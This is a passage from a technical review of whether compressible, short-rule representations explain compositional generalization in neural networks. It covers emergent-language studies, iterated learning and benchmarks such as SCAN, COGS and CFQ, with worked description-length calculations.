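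The split is also an unusual test of combination, since a network that sees a value in only three objects may fail because it hasn't learned the word for that value, rather than because it can't combine the word with others. Auersperger and Pecina acknowledge this objection and reply that people can learn from so few examples.

Their most informative result may come from an experiment in which they trained receivers directly on a language they had written themselves. The language was regular and word-by-word, and some of its words consisted of a doubled symbol. Receivers of the original design got every ordinary test item right but averaged only 44 per cent on the rare value. A smaller version, with 100 hidden units instead of 500, reached 81 per cent, and receivers with attention got almost everything right. The language and its description length in any fixed programming language were the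 same each time, so the difference in accuracy came from the receiver.

### Variation or lack of structure?

Conklin and Smith (2023) defend compositionality differently in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, arguing that emergent languages are compositional but vary in ways that lower the usual scores and make them look unstructured. Natural languages also vary while following rules. For example, English speakers can say "loves" or "adores", and many languages allow several word orders.

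We can check this on the grid of 961 objects. Suppose each colour and shape has two synonyms and the sender picks one at random for each object. Or suppose it has one word per value, with separate words for colours and shapes, but puts them in random order. (The figures assume one message per object.)

| Language | C^L | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word per value, fixed order | About 31 | 1 | 1 |
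| Two synonyms per value | About 15 | About 0.70 | About 0.67 |
| One word per value, random order | About 31 | About 0.70 | About 0 |

Synonyms double the dictionary, which adds bits, but the language remains far more compressible than a list. Free word order adds almost no bits, because the decoder can look up each word wherever it appears, but it eliminates positional disentanglement. A language can therefore score low on the proxies and still have a short description, which supports Conklin and Smith's argument against them.

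To measure variation directly, they introduced four scores, for synonymy, homonymy (one symbol with several meanings), freedom of word order and entanglement. Each score runs from 0 for a perfectly regular language to 1 for a random one. Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), gives the details. The networks used messages of up to six characters to describe sentences made of a subject, a verb and an object, each with 25 possible values. They tested the networks on a random test set and on a compositional split designed to make the combinations in training and testing very different. They did 20 runs for each of three network sizes.

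| Hidden units | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, compositional split | Average variation | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 800 | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.14 |

Larger networks developed more variable languages without generalizing any worse. Early in training, more regular languages did better on the compositional split, but this relationship faded as training went on. Conklin interprets this to mean that a language has to be regular enough for the task, and that further regularity makes little difference. By the end of training, all the languages have passed that threshold, so a study that examined only finished languages, as Chaabouni and colleagues' did, would find no correlation even though regularity had mattered earlier.

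Conklin took steps to test this restricted-range argument. Accuracy on the random split was so close to the ceiling that there was little variation to correlate. This was one reason for adding the compositional split, where accuracy varied much more between runs. The relationship still faded, so a ceiling on accuracy can't be the only explanation. But the languages again didn't cover the regular end of the scale, since no run had an average variation below 0.43. Conklin leaves open whether regularity would predict generalization among languages closer to 0.

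The early correlation doesn't establish that regularity causes generalization either. Regularity and accuracy both rose during training, and the statistical model may not have fully removed this shared improvement, even though it allowed each run its own trend over time. Conklin also mentions that regular languages may have been easier for the receiver to learn at that stage, as they were for Chaabouni and colleagues' new receivers.

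A more basic problem is that Conklin and Smith treat generalization as the sign that a language is compositional. By that definition, no language can generalize without being compositional, and no experiment could show that compositionality fails to predict generalization. They have independent evidence of structure in some languages. Among the runs of the smallest network, even the language with the freest word order tended to put verbs first, subjects in the middle and objects last. But that language resembles Chaabouni and colleagues' leaky language more than their heavily entangled one, and synonyms and flexible word order may not account for a code in which every symbol depends on both attributes. A description length would help because researchers could compute it without knowing whether the language generalized.

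### Has newer work settled it?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Chaabouni and colleagues' correlation test on a comparable scale, and earlier follow-ups disagree. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) relies on topographic similarity because of a reported correlation of 0.83 with generalization accuracy, which it attributes to Rita and colleagues. *Emergent Communication* (2022) found that, in a game with images, training changes that improved generalization did not produce matching gains in topographic similarity. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a correlation across different training methods or grid sizes can be high even if there is none among runs of the same kind.

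Recent work has mostly questioned how compositionality is measured. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) uses Conklin and Smith's scores alongside topographic similarity because a compositional language with synonyms or free word order can score low on the latter. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) makes a similar criticism of topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement. Topographic similarity remains common, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still describes it as a tool for assessing how well agents generalize.

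Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, give a new example of a code with a short rule but no separate words. They used two language models with fixed weights, which could improve only through changes to their prompts and a short memory of earlier rounds. The sender described an object in a message of binary symbols, and the receiver had to pick it out from a set of candidates.

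In one version, each object was a string of three letters from an alphabet of six, and each message had eight binary symbols. A code that gives each letter its own fixed positions would need nine symbols, because it takes three to distinguish six letters. A code for whole objects fits in eight, since there are 216 objects and 256 possible messages. One such code treats the three letters as the digits of a base-six number and writes that number in binary. Most symbols then depend on more than one letter, even though the rule can be stated in a line or two.

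The models at first performed near chance. Anand and colleagues then penalized the sender for using one message for several objects, kept successful rounds in the receiver's memory, and optimized the sender before the receiver. After these changes, some runs arrived at a place-value code that worked for new objects, but others did not. This supports the idea that a short rule can generalize without a separate symbol or block of symbols for each attribute, at least when the learners already know arithmetic. Recurrent networks that start from random weights don't, so a code that is short to describe for a learner that knows arithmetic might be long to describe for them.

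## Does pressure to compress make learners generalize better?

Compressible codes and good generalization could be correlated because some third factor causes both. A stronger test is to change the training so that codes with long descriptions disappear, then check whether accuracy on new combinations rises. The most common way to do this is iterated learning, in which each new learner learns the code from the previous one. The method comes from research on how human languages evolve.

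### Passing a code to new learners

On the grid of 961 objects, iterated learning could work like this:

1. A sender and a receiver play the game until they share a code.
2. We record the sender's messages for a sample of the objects, say 300.
3. A new sender with random weights trains to reproduce those 300 messages.
4. The new sender plays the game with a receiver, and training changes any messages that cause errors.
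5. The new sender becomes the teacher, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

In a word-by-word language, the names of 300 random objects include each of the 62 words about ten times. A new sender that learns the rule can name the other 661 objects correctly, so the language is passed on unchanged. If the names are unrelated, the sample contains no information about the missing ones, and the new sender has to invent about two-thirds of the language. Invented names tend to follow whatever pattern the sender has learned, so regular names gradually replace irregular ones.

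Some versions show the new learner all the training data but limit how long it can train, so names that take a long time to learn get lost. Either way, the codes that survive are the ones this kind of network learns easily, and those don't always have a low K. Kharitonov and Baroni's LSTMs took about four times as many epochs to learn to undo the entangled code as to copy the word-by-word one, so the entangled code would probably not last many generations of LSTMs.

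### All 256 ways to name four objects

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* offers an explanation of why networks learn regular codes faster. In its example, four objects (a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle) each get a name made of two binary symbols. Suppose a network trains on the blue box with the name 00. Because networks respond similarly to similar inputs, the update also changes the predictions for the blue circle and the red box. In a regular code, where the first symbol gives the color and the second gives the shape, the blue circle's name also starts with 0 and the red box's name also ends with 0, so the update partly teaches those names too. In an irregular code, more of these changes favor the wrong symbols, and later updates have to undo them.

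To test this, the thesis trained a network on each of the 256 possible codes for naming the four objects, including those that give several objects the same name. In 24 of the codes, every object has its own name, and eight of those 24 are word-by-word. The network learned the eight word-by-word codes faster than the other 16, but it learned the four codes that use a single name for everything fastest.

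Among the 256 codes, those with shorter descriptions generally took less time to learn. The correlation between description length and learning time was between 0.44 and 0.69 in all 12 settings that used a plain feed-forward network. When a ResNet (a common type of image network) was trained with the Adam algorithm, the correlation was negative, at −0.51 or −0.29 depending on the loss function. Iterated learning can only amplify a bias the learner already has, so it might favour longer codes with that combination.

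The correlation is also weak evidence about which codes networks prefer among those that keep all the objects distinct, because 232 of the 256 codes give the same message to at least two objects. With only two values per attribute, the 16 one-to-one codes that aren't word-by-word can't be lists of unrelated names either. One of their two symbols always depends on whether the colour and the shape have the same number, which is addition modulo 2. These entangled codes count as long only because the thesis measured description length with grammars that have no arithmetic. So the experiment shows that networks prefer word-by-word codes to entangled ones, but not that they prefer short rules of every kind. It also doesn't test generalization, since each network trained on all four objects.

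### Learnable but useless

Networks learn very quickly to use a single name for everything, which is a serious problem for compression as a training goal. *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023) builds on a hypothesis from Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith (2015), who study language evolution. They propose that compositional languages emerge when a language has to be both easy to learn and useful for communication.

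If a language on the grid only has to be easy to learn, it should degenerate until one message covers every object. Compression alone can therefore erase the difference between a red square and a red circle, and then no readout can recover it. If the same two agents only have to communicate, any code with 961 distinct messages works, including a holistic one, which names each object as a whole. If they have to communicate and new learners keep replacing them, the word-by-word language has an advantage over both the single-message language and the holistic one.

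Ren and colleagues describe the requirements for generalization as a "ladder of compositionality" with four rungs:

1. The representation lacks some of the information about the attributes that matter for the task.
2. It has all of that information, but also irrelevant details, such as the background of a picture.
3. It has exactly the relevant information, so that representations and combinations of attributes correspond one to one.
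4. It also preserves the structure of the attributes, with a separate part of the representation for each one.

Ren and colleagues hypothesize that compositional generalization roughly requires the fourth rung. Training methods based on mutual information can't reliably move a learner there from the third rung, because unrelated names identify an object just as well as a dictionary does. Mappings on the fourth rung have the shortest descriptions of all the one-to-one mappings, so Ren and colleagues look for a way to add pressure to compress.

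The fourth rung is too strict as a requirement, at least for messages. Chaabouni and colleagues found a heavily entangled language with more than 99 per cent accuracy on new combinations. Kharitonov and Baroni's entangled code has a short description but is only on the third rung, yet receivers generalized well with it when the task needed the same sums and differences. The hypothesis is more plausible for the last layer before a simple readout, where Uselis and colleagues proved a related result.

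### What iterated learning does to the compression score

Of the researchers discussed here, only Elmoznino and colleagues measured C^L with and without iterated learning. In their game, a perfect word-by-word language would score 8.

Without iterated learning, C^L was 1, the minimum, meaning that knowing the messages saved no bits compared with listing the objects. A language with one message for everything would also score 1, but agents trained this way usually communicate successfully, so the languages were probably holistic. The two-pressure hypothesis predicts holistic languages when agents communicate without new learners. With iterated learning, the code length given the messages was much lower and C^L was higher. Topographic similarity was also higher with iterated learning. The comparison used five runs for each method.

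C^L rises partly because of the procedure itself, since iterated learning keeps languages that new networks learn quickly, and a prequential code length measures how quickly a new network learns. The result confirms that the pressure worked, but Elmoznino and colleagues withheld no objects from the game, so it doesn't show whether languages with higher C^L generalized better.

### Images with withheld combinations

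Ren and colleagues did test new combinations. They trained a ResNet on 3dShapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects in a room, to calculate a weighted sum of four attributes: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size. The test pictures had combinations of these attributes that never appeared in training.

The method needs something like a message inside the network, so it adds a layer called a simplicial embedding. This layer divides the representation into groups of numbers and rescales each group so that its numbers are positive and add up to 1. When one number in a group is close to 1, the rest are close to 0, and the group acts as a symbol. Unlike a true symbol, it lets error signals pass through, so the whole network can train in the usual way.

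In each generation, a new encoder first learns to imitate the old encoder's symbols, then trains on the task together with a new readout. Ren and colleagues compared five methods:

| Method | New learners? | Symbol-like layer? | Error on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | Baseline |
| Symbol-like layer only | No | Yes | No improvement |
| Iterated learning only | Yes | No | No improvement |
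| Both | Yes | Yes | Clearly lower |
| Training on the true attributes first | No | Yes | Lowest |

The networks trained with iterated learning did slightly worse on the training pictures, so a better fit to the training data does not explain the lower error. Topographic similarity rose more with iterated learning and the symbol-like layer together than with the layer alone, and iterated learning alone did not raise it above the baseline. We would expect this pattern if a more regular representation caused the improvement.

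It also shows that neither replacing learners nor discretization is enough by itself. But the combination could still help for a reason unrelated to description length, and Ren and colleagues did not compute a compression score for these networks. The method that started from the true attributes doesn't show whether description length is the reason, because it gave the network extra information as well as a regular representation.

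The best evidence for their explanation comes from how the new encoder learns the symbols. For each picture, the old encoder gives a probability to every possible symbol, and the new one trains on symbols drawn at random from these probabilities. The less confident the old encoder is about a picture, the more often the symbol changes during training and the harder it is for the new encoder to memorize.

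Ren and colleagues give the example of a blue apple. The new encoder may already use a particular symbol for blue circles, squares and stars. If the old encoder's output for the apple is uncertain and happens to be that symbol, the new encoder learns it faster than the alternatives because it fits the pattern it has already learned. Regular choices therefore replace idiosyncratic ones over time.

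When Ren and colleagues always used the most probable symbol instead of a random draw, performance fell substantially. Both versions replaced learners and used discrete symbols, so neither feature explains the difference. This supports the idea that filtering out irregular choices matters. However, random draws also convey how uncertain the old encoder is, which could help for reasons unrelated to how regular the code is.

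### Molecules

Ren and colleagues also predicted properties of molecules, where nobody knows the true parts. They used two network designs, GCN and GIN, which process a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. The molhiv dataset has one yes-or-no property, and the molpcba dataset has 128. The scores below measure how well the networks ranked molecules with a property above those without it, and each dataset uses a different scale. The baseline had an extra layer to match the size of the other networks. For the harder test, the networks trained only on the half of the training data that was less similar to the test molecules.

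| Test | Network | Baseline | Symbol-like layer only | Layer and iterated learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| molhiv, standard | GCN | 75.6 | 78.4 | 79.1 |
| molhiv, standard | GIN | 77.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| molpcba, standard | GCN | 22.7 | 25.9 | 27.2 |
| molpcba, standard | GIN | 22.9 | 25.7 | 28.0 |
| molhiv, harder | GCN | 72.2 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| molhiv, harder | GIN | 69.8 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| molpcba, harder | GCN | 20.6 | 22.1 | 21.9 |
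| molpcba, harder | GIN | 21.0 | 21.5 | 23.9 |

On the standard tests, the layer alone produced between 54 and 80 per cent of the total gain. Ren and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may already create more pressure to compress when the data come from a complex process. On the harder tests, adding iterated learning made a clear difference only for the GIN on molpcba. The other three differences were small compared with the variation between the five runs. These tests also measure compositional generalization less directly than the one with pictures. Ren and colleagues argue that they correspond well to it, but we don't know the molecules' true parts, so we can't check that every test molecule is a new combination of familiar ones.

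A follow-up experiment suggests that the task matters at least as much as iterated learning. Ren and colleagues froze the networks and trained a linear readout to detect ten chemical structures, such as a benzene ring, in new molecules. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With both the layer and iterated learning, networks trained on one molpcba property averaged 0.867, while networks trained on all 128 properties averaged 0.927, even with a tenth of the data. Removing iterated learning but keeping the layer lowered these scores by less than 0.01. Training on more properties, which required the network to distinguish more molecules, therefore improved the representation much more than the pressure to compress added by iterated learning.

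### How much does resetting explain?

Elberg, Petrache and Parra (2025), in *A Comunication Framework for Compositional Generation*, add a comparison missing from Ren and colleagues' experiments, in which they reset the sender without letting the new one imitate the old one. They used a version of the same set of pictures, with six attributes. Their compositional split includes every attribute value in training but withholds most combinations. A sender described each picture in ten symbols from an alphabet of 25, and a receiver had to reconstruct the picture from the message.

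The table shows results on the test set, averaged over ten runs. Image error measures how different the reconstruction looks from the original. In two of the methods, the sender also had to make the messages in each batch as different from one another as possible.

| Training method | Topographic similarity | Image error |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 0.018 | 0.461 |
| Resets without imitation | 0.239 | 0.218 |
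| Imitation, judged after every symbol | 0.221 | 0.213 |
| Imitation, judged on the final picture | 0.234 | 0.190 |
| Judged after every symbol, with varied messages | 0.249 | 0.194 |
| Judged on the final picture, with varied messages | 0.267 | 0.190 |

Resets alone produced about 90 per cent of the total reduction in image error. Without them, the sender ended up using almost the same message for every picture. Elberg and colleagues conclude that even random disturbances are enough to break up such collapsed codes. Most of the gain may therefore come from escaping collapse rather than from passing on an easily learned code. But a new sender has to work with a receiver that knows the old code, so resets without imitation may still put some pressure on the code to be learnable.

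Adding imitation to resets did improve results, at least when judged on the final picture, where the error fell from 0.218 to 0.190. Topographic similarity doesn't explain this improvement, since it was slightly higher with resets alone. Elberg and colleagues took all the measurements at epoch 200 because every method got worse with enough further training, so the results describe the methods near their best.

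The two-pressure hypothesis does not predict the collapse without resets for agents that only communicate, but differences between this game and Elmoznino and colleagues' may explain it. This game penalized the agents very little for confusing two similar pictures. The receiver also had to guess the picture again after each symbol, which rewarded the sender for putting as much information as possible into the first few symbols. The game therefore included pressure to compress from the start, with little to counteract it.

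### Compressing the wrong thing

Pressure for short messages can conflict with pressure for a short rule. Elberg and colleagues give an example with k attributes of two values each, where training contains a random eighth of the combinations. A code with one symbol per attribute needs k binary symbols per message. A code that numbers the training objects needs only k − 3, because there are an eighth as many objects to distinguish. A sender rewarded only for short messages should therefore number the objects, which leaves no messages for new combinations.

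With ten attributes, there are 128 training objects. Numbering them shortens each message from ten symbols to seven, which saves 384 bits. But the receiver needs a list of which object each number stands for, which takes 128 × 10 = 1,280 bits. The word-by-word code needs only a rule for each of the ten positions. C^L would favour the word-by-word code, because its denominator includes the rule but not the length of the messages.

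This was one reason for adding a reward for varied messages, which made the code shorten more slowly. Without that reward, the imitation methods came close to using only five symbols, the minimum for giving each of the 480,000 combinations its own message. The reward lowered the image error on new combinations from 0.213 to 0.194 when imitation was judged after every symbol, but hardly changed it when judged on the final picture.

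Researchers can also limit the size of the network, hoping that one too small to memorize a list will have to learn rules. The results are mixed. Smaller receivers did better on Auersperger and Pecina's rare value, but Chaabouni and colleagues' smaller networks still failed on small grids, and Conklin's smallest networks had the most regular languages but the lowest accuracy on the compositional split. Shrinking a network may keep it from learning the rule as well as from memorizing exceptions.

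## What do systematic-generalization benchmarks show about short rules?

The best-known benchmarks for compositional generalization in language consist of sentences that researchers generated from a small set of rules, so a short description of both the training and test items exists. Networks often fail to find this description, and how often they fail depends much more on which combinations appear in training than on how short the rules are.

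### Three data sets and what they withhold

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. "Jump left", for example, becomes LTURN JUMP. The vocabulary has 13 words and six actions. SCAN has 102 commands without a conjunction, such as "walk around left twice". Joining any two of them with "and" or "after" gives another 2 × 102² commands, for a total of 20,910.

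Listing all the action sequences would take about 774,000 bits. The rules take far fewer, because "twice" means the same thing whatever comes before it. A program of 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, would probably be enough.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English, which a network has to translate into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1), which means roughly that there is a cat and a smiling event, and the cat does the smiling.

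In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) built CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions to translate into database queries. For example, "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands in for a name, becomes a query that counts the matches for "M0 is a film writer". The researchers count 443 rules used to generate CFQ and 38 for SCAN.

Each data set has compositional splits that withhold combinations in a different way:

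| Split | Example from training | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, added verb | "Jump" on its own, and "run twice" | "Jump twice" |
| SCAN, length | Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions |
| COGS, familiar structure | "A hedgehog ate the cake" | "The baby liked the hedgehog" |
| COGS, new structure | "Noah ate the cake on the plate" | "The cake on the table burned" |
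| CFQ | "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" | "Who produced Inception?" |

The added-verb split withholds all 7,706 longer commands that contain "jump" from training. COGS tests 21 kinds of withheld combination, with 1,000 sentences for each. When a case depends on a particular word, the training set usually includes only one example of that word in its familiar role.

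### The original results

The table gives the original accuracies. The SCAN figures are the best averages among 180 network designs, and the COGS and CFQ figures are ranges across three designs.

| Data set | Accuracy on familiar kinds of item | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| SCAN, length | 99.8% | 20.8% |
| COGS | 96–99% | 16–35% |
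| CFQ | 97.4–98.5% | 14.9–18.9% |

"Jump" and "turn left" combine with other words by almost the same short rules, so description length doesn't explain the gap between them. Lake and Baroni point to the training outputs, where LTURN occurs for many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurs only alone. The network therefore learns how to use LTURN in longer sequences.

Even the success with "turn left" wasn't systematic. One typical network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

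In COGS, networks had the most trouble with new sentence structures. Kim and Linzen found that accuracy was zero or near zero when a phrase like "on the table" modified a subject for the first time, or when clauses were nested more deeply than in training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) makes a similar distinction and describes the easier cases, with familiar structures, as filling fixed templates.

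Networks fail on long outputs partly because they stop at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced their best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy on the length split rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent. The remaining errors were in the actions themselves.

### Same rules, different split

Keysers and colleagues designed a way to vary the difficulty of a split without changing the data set. They call the individual rules atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. Compound divergence measures how much the compounds in training and test differ:

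D = 1 − Σ_k p_k^0.1 × q_k^0.9

Here p_k is the share of compound k in the training data and q_k is its share in the test data. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if training and test have no compounds in common.

Suppose the test contains two compounds in equal numbers. If training contains only one of them, D is 0.46. If the other makes up 1 per cent of the training data, D falls to 0.13. The small exponent on p_k causes this drop, and Keysers and colleagues chose it because they care more about whether a compound appears in training than about how often. For atoms, they use a similar formula with equal exponents and keep the divergence at or below 0.02, so the rules appear in the test in nearly the same proportions as in training.

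The CFQ splits ranged from random ones, with a compound divergence of 0, to the most difficult ones, at about 0.7. Compound divergence explained 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained only 11 to 22 per cent. The same 443 rules generated every split, so the length of the correct description stayed constant while accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to below 20.

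The pattern held for SCAN too, although networks trained on it stayed close to 100 per cent accuracy up to a divergence of about 0.2. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the pattern also appears in architectures designed for compositional generalization. Researchers have since applied the method to data not generated by a grammar (*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, 2020).

### Good compression, wrong extension

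A network can compress one of these data sets well and still fail on withheld combinations. For SCAN, we can roughly estimate how well, because Lake and Baroni trained the design that did best overall on random samples of different sizes:

| Share of commands in training | Accuracy on new commands |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 5% |
| 2% | About 54% |
| 4% | About 93% |
| 80% | 99.7% |

Suppose a prequential code records whether the network translates each new command correctly and, if it doesn't, stores the correct actions using 37 bits on average. If accuracy never falls as the training set grows, the whole data set takes at most about 70,000 bits, an eleventh of what the full list takes. Yet when Lake and Baroni trained a network of the same design on data where "jump" appeared only as a command by itself, it got 0.08 per cent of the longer "jump" commands right.

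One weakness of this comparison is that the two results come from networks trained on different data. COGS avoids this problem because Kim and Linzen gave both tests to the same trained networks. These networks correctly translated nearly all new sentences of familiar kinds but got most of the withheld combinations wrong. Because they were so accurate on the familiar kinds, a prequential code would need few bits for further sentences of those kinds. The Occam bound covers only the familiar kinds, so it is consistent with both results.

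In COGS, repeated runs of the same design had almost identical accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence, but their accuracy on withheld combinations had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points. Late performance on familiar data therefore couldn't have predicted which runs would generalize better. A full prequential score might have predicted this slightly better, but Kim and Linzen didn't compute one.

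These results show that compressing the training data is not sufficient for compositional generalization. They leave open whether a compressible representation is sufficient, because a network may compress its data well without giving "jump" a representation that follows the same pattern as those of "run" and "walk".

### What later training has changed

Some of these scores have risen a great deal. Fu and Liu fine-tuned the pretrained language models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the benchmarks. They first trained the models to imitate correct outputs, then used reinforcement learning to reward complete answers. The second figure in each pair below is the better result from their two reinforcement-learning methods.

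| Test | Original best | Llama: imitation, then reinforcement | Qwen: imitation, then reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 20.8% | 11.9%, 23.4% | 18.4%, 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.3% | 69.0%, 71.5% | 78.1%, 79.1% |
| COGS | 35% | 81.1%, 83.9% | 82.1%, 83.2% |
| CFQ | 18.9% | 81.1%, 83.9% | 78.7%, 80.8% |

COGS and CFQ are now much easier, but SCAN's length split is still almost as hard as it was. The lower scores on "turn left" may be due to differences in training, since Lake and Baroni trained their networks on that command unusually often and got worse results when they didn't. Fu and Liu did not test "jump". Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so these scores are weak evidence of what the largest models can do.

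The gains from pretraining are hard to interpret as evidence about short rules on COGS and CFQ. A large English pretraining corpus almost certainly contains "hedgehog" as the object of a verb, so COGS no longer withholds that combination from the model the way Kim and Linzen intended. The corpus may even contain the published test items. SCAN's long action sequences have fewer counterparts in ordinary text, which could be why pretraining helps less on SCAN.

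Reinforcement learning seems to have helped mainly by changing which answer the model gave first. On the SCAN length split, the imitation-trained Llama model got 11 per cent of test items right on its first attempt and 24 per cent right in at least one of ten attempts. After reinforcement learning, it got up to 24 per cent right on its first attempt, and allowing ten attempts added almost nothing. On CFQ and another set of database questions, Fu and Liu found that imitation-trained models' wrong answers contained more fragments common in the training data. Those models could sometimes produce the right combination but ranked a familiar one higher.

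Increasing model size alone has helped less. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning larger pretrained models either didn't improve results or made them worse. Larger models improved when they learned from examples in the prompt, but they still performed worse than smaller fine-tuned models.

Another approach, meta-learning, trains a network on many small generalization problems so that it practices applying what it has just learned to new cases. Lake and Baroni proposed this in their original paper and published such a method in 2023. Conklin used meta-learning on SCAN and COGS, building the practice problems from the benchmarks' own training data. Meta-learning changes how readily the network finds the correct rules without changing the length of those rules.

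### Coverage as a rival predictor

Coverage, the number and variety of combinations in training, may predict generalization better than the length of the rule. In Lake and Baroni's added-verb test, when training included 8 longer "jump" commands, the best network got 38.3 per cent of the rest right. It got 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. Kim and Linzen raised accuracy on COGS cases with familiar structures by giving 100 examples of each word instead of one, but making the Transformer five times larger did not help.

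The number of possible combinations also matters, as it did for emergent languages. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained a simulated learner to carry out three-word instructions, using a third of the possible instructions each time. The learner succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the untrained instructions when there were 180 possible instructions, and on 29 per cent when there were 48. But the number of training instructions also fell, from 60 to 16, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having more varied combinations from the effect of having more data.

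Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, did separate them. They used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command joined two halves with "and" or "after". During training, a verb such as "jump" occurred only in the second half of commands with one conjunction and only in the first half of commands with the other. The test put "jump" in the half where it had never occurred with that conjunction.

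They then varied the entropy of the verbs in the half where "jump" was allowed:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log2 p(v)

H is 0 if that half always contains "jump" and 3 bits if all eight verbs are equally common there. Wold and colleagues raised H in two ways. In one, they gradually made all the other verbs more common. In the other, they started with "jump" and added verbs one at a time, keeping the included verbs equally common.

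Accuracy rose with entropy for three common types of network, whichever way the researchers raised entropy. At 2 bits, the Transformer's accuracy was close to 100 per cent when all eight verbs occurred and around 80 per cent when only four did. At 1 bit, all three types did poorly. Neither the number of different training commands (3,000, 4,000 or 6,000) nor the size of the network made much difference at a given entropy.

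Networks generalized better even though they saw fewer examples of "jump", which accounts for all of the verbs in its half at zero entropy but only an eighth when all eight verbs are equally common. They apparently improved because they saw other verbs in the same place and could learn that the verbs were interchangeable.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that in vision, more varied combinations improved generalization, but more data alone was not enough. *COGITAO* (2025) tested a suggestion by Redhardt and colleagues (2025) that larger models would generalize better. It found no noticeable difference on new combinations between models with 1, 5 and 25 million parameters, each trained on 100,000 visual puzzles. That is a narrow range of sizes, so the suggestion could still hold for much larger models, or for training data with better coverage.

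### Does coverage make the short rule the cheapest fit?

Coverage and description length may be connected. A network trained on only a few combinations can handle them as special cases. Each new combination requires another special case, whereas a general rule covers it without getting longer. With enough variety, the general rule becomes the shortest description of the training data.

Lake and Baroni's results with extra "jump" commands fit this explanation. If each command takes about 37 bits to memorize, 8 of them take about 300 bits and 32 take about 1,200. Learning that "jump" combines like "run" takes the same number of bits whether there are 8 commands or 32.

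We can do a similar calculation for Wold and colleagues' experiment, using only commands with one conjunction. In training, "jump" never occurs in the first half of these commands. A learner could use one dictionary of eight verbs for both halves, at 3 bits per verb. Or it could use a separate dictionary for each half, containing only the verbs that occur in that half, which leaves seven verbs in the first. Both options fit the training data, but only the shared dictionary handles "jump" in the first half.

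| Verbs in the second half | Entropy, if equally common | Separate dictionaries | Shared dictionary | Bits saved by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 bits | 24 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 27 bits | 24 bits | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 33 bits | 24 bits | 9 |
| 8 | 3 | 45 bits | 24 bits | 21 |

At zero entropy, sharing saves nothing, so a preference for short rules does not favor the dictionary that generalizes. The saving grows as verbs are added, as does accuracy.

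The explanation works less well when all eight verbs occur but some are rare. Sharing a dictionary saves 21 bits however rare they are. A learner could instead ignore the rare verbs and correct its mistakes afterwards, but at an entropy of 1 bit, correcting 6,000 commands would take about 6,000 bits. The shared dictionary is clearly the shortest option, but accuracy was poor at low entropy and rose as the rare verbs became more common. Description length in an ordinary programming language doesn't predict this gradual change.

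A description length that depends on the learner might explain why coverage helps generalization. Rare verbs contribute little to each training update, so a network could take a long time to learn to share one dictionary across verbs. Wold and colleagues also tested a network that treats all verbs as interchangeable by design, and it succeeded at every entropy level, including zero. For that network, separate dictionaries are not a short alternative to a shared one. This fits the idea that coverage helps by favouring a rule that is short for the learner, but the study did not measure description length and so did not test the idea directly.

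These experiments also support the earlier point that easily compressed training data can harm generalization, since networks did better with more varied data.

### Tasks that let a network forget

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) uses "compressibility" in a different sense. It studies looped Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can therefore take more steps on longer problems. The networks are trained on short chains of operations and tested on longer ones. Like SCAN's length split, this tests whether a network can keep applying a known rule over more steps, rather than whether it can handle new pairings of familiar words.

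In one task, each step multiplies the current number by a given number, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by M. The task is compressible in Liang and colleagues' sense if later steps can turn different intermediate numbers into the same answer. With M = 50 and a multiplier of 10, for example, 3 and 8 both become 31, so the network no longer needs to store which one it had. If M is prime, only multipliers that are multiples of M merge different numbers.

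This barely changes the length of the rule, since a program for M = 29 is as short as one for M = 30, but it did affect the results. Liang and colleagues compared two set-ups. In MR-Loop, the number of passes through the layers matches the length of the input, while in DR-Loop it can vary independently.

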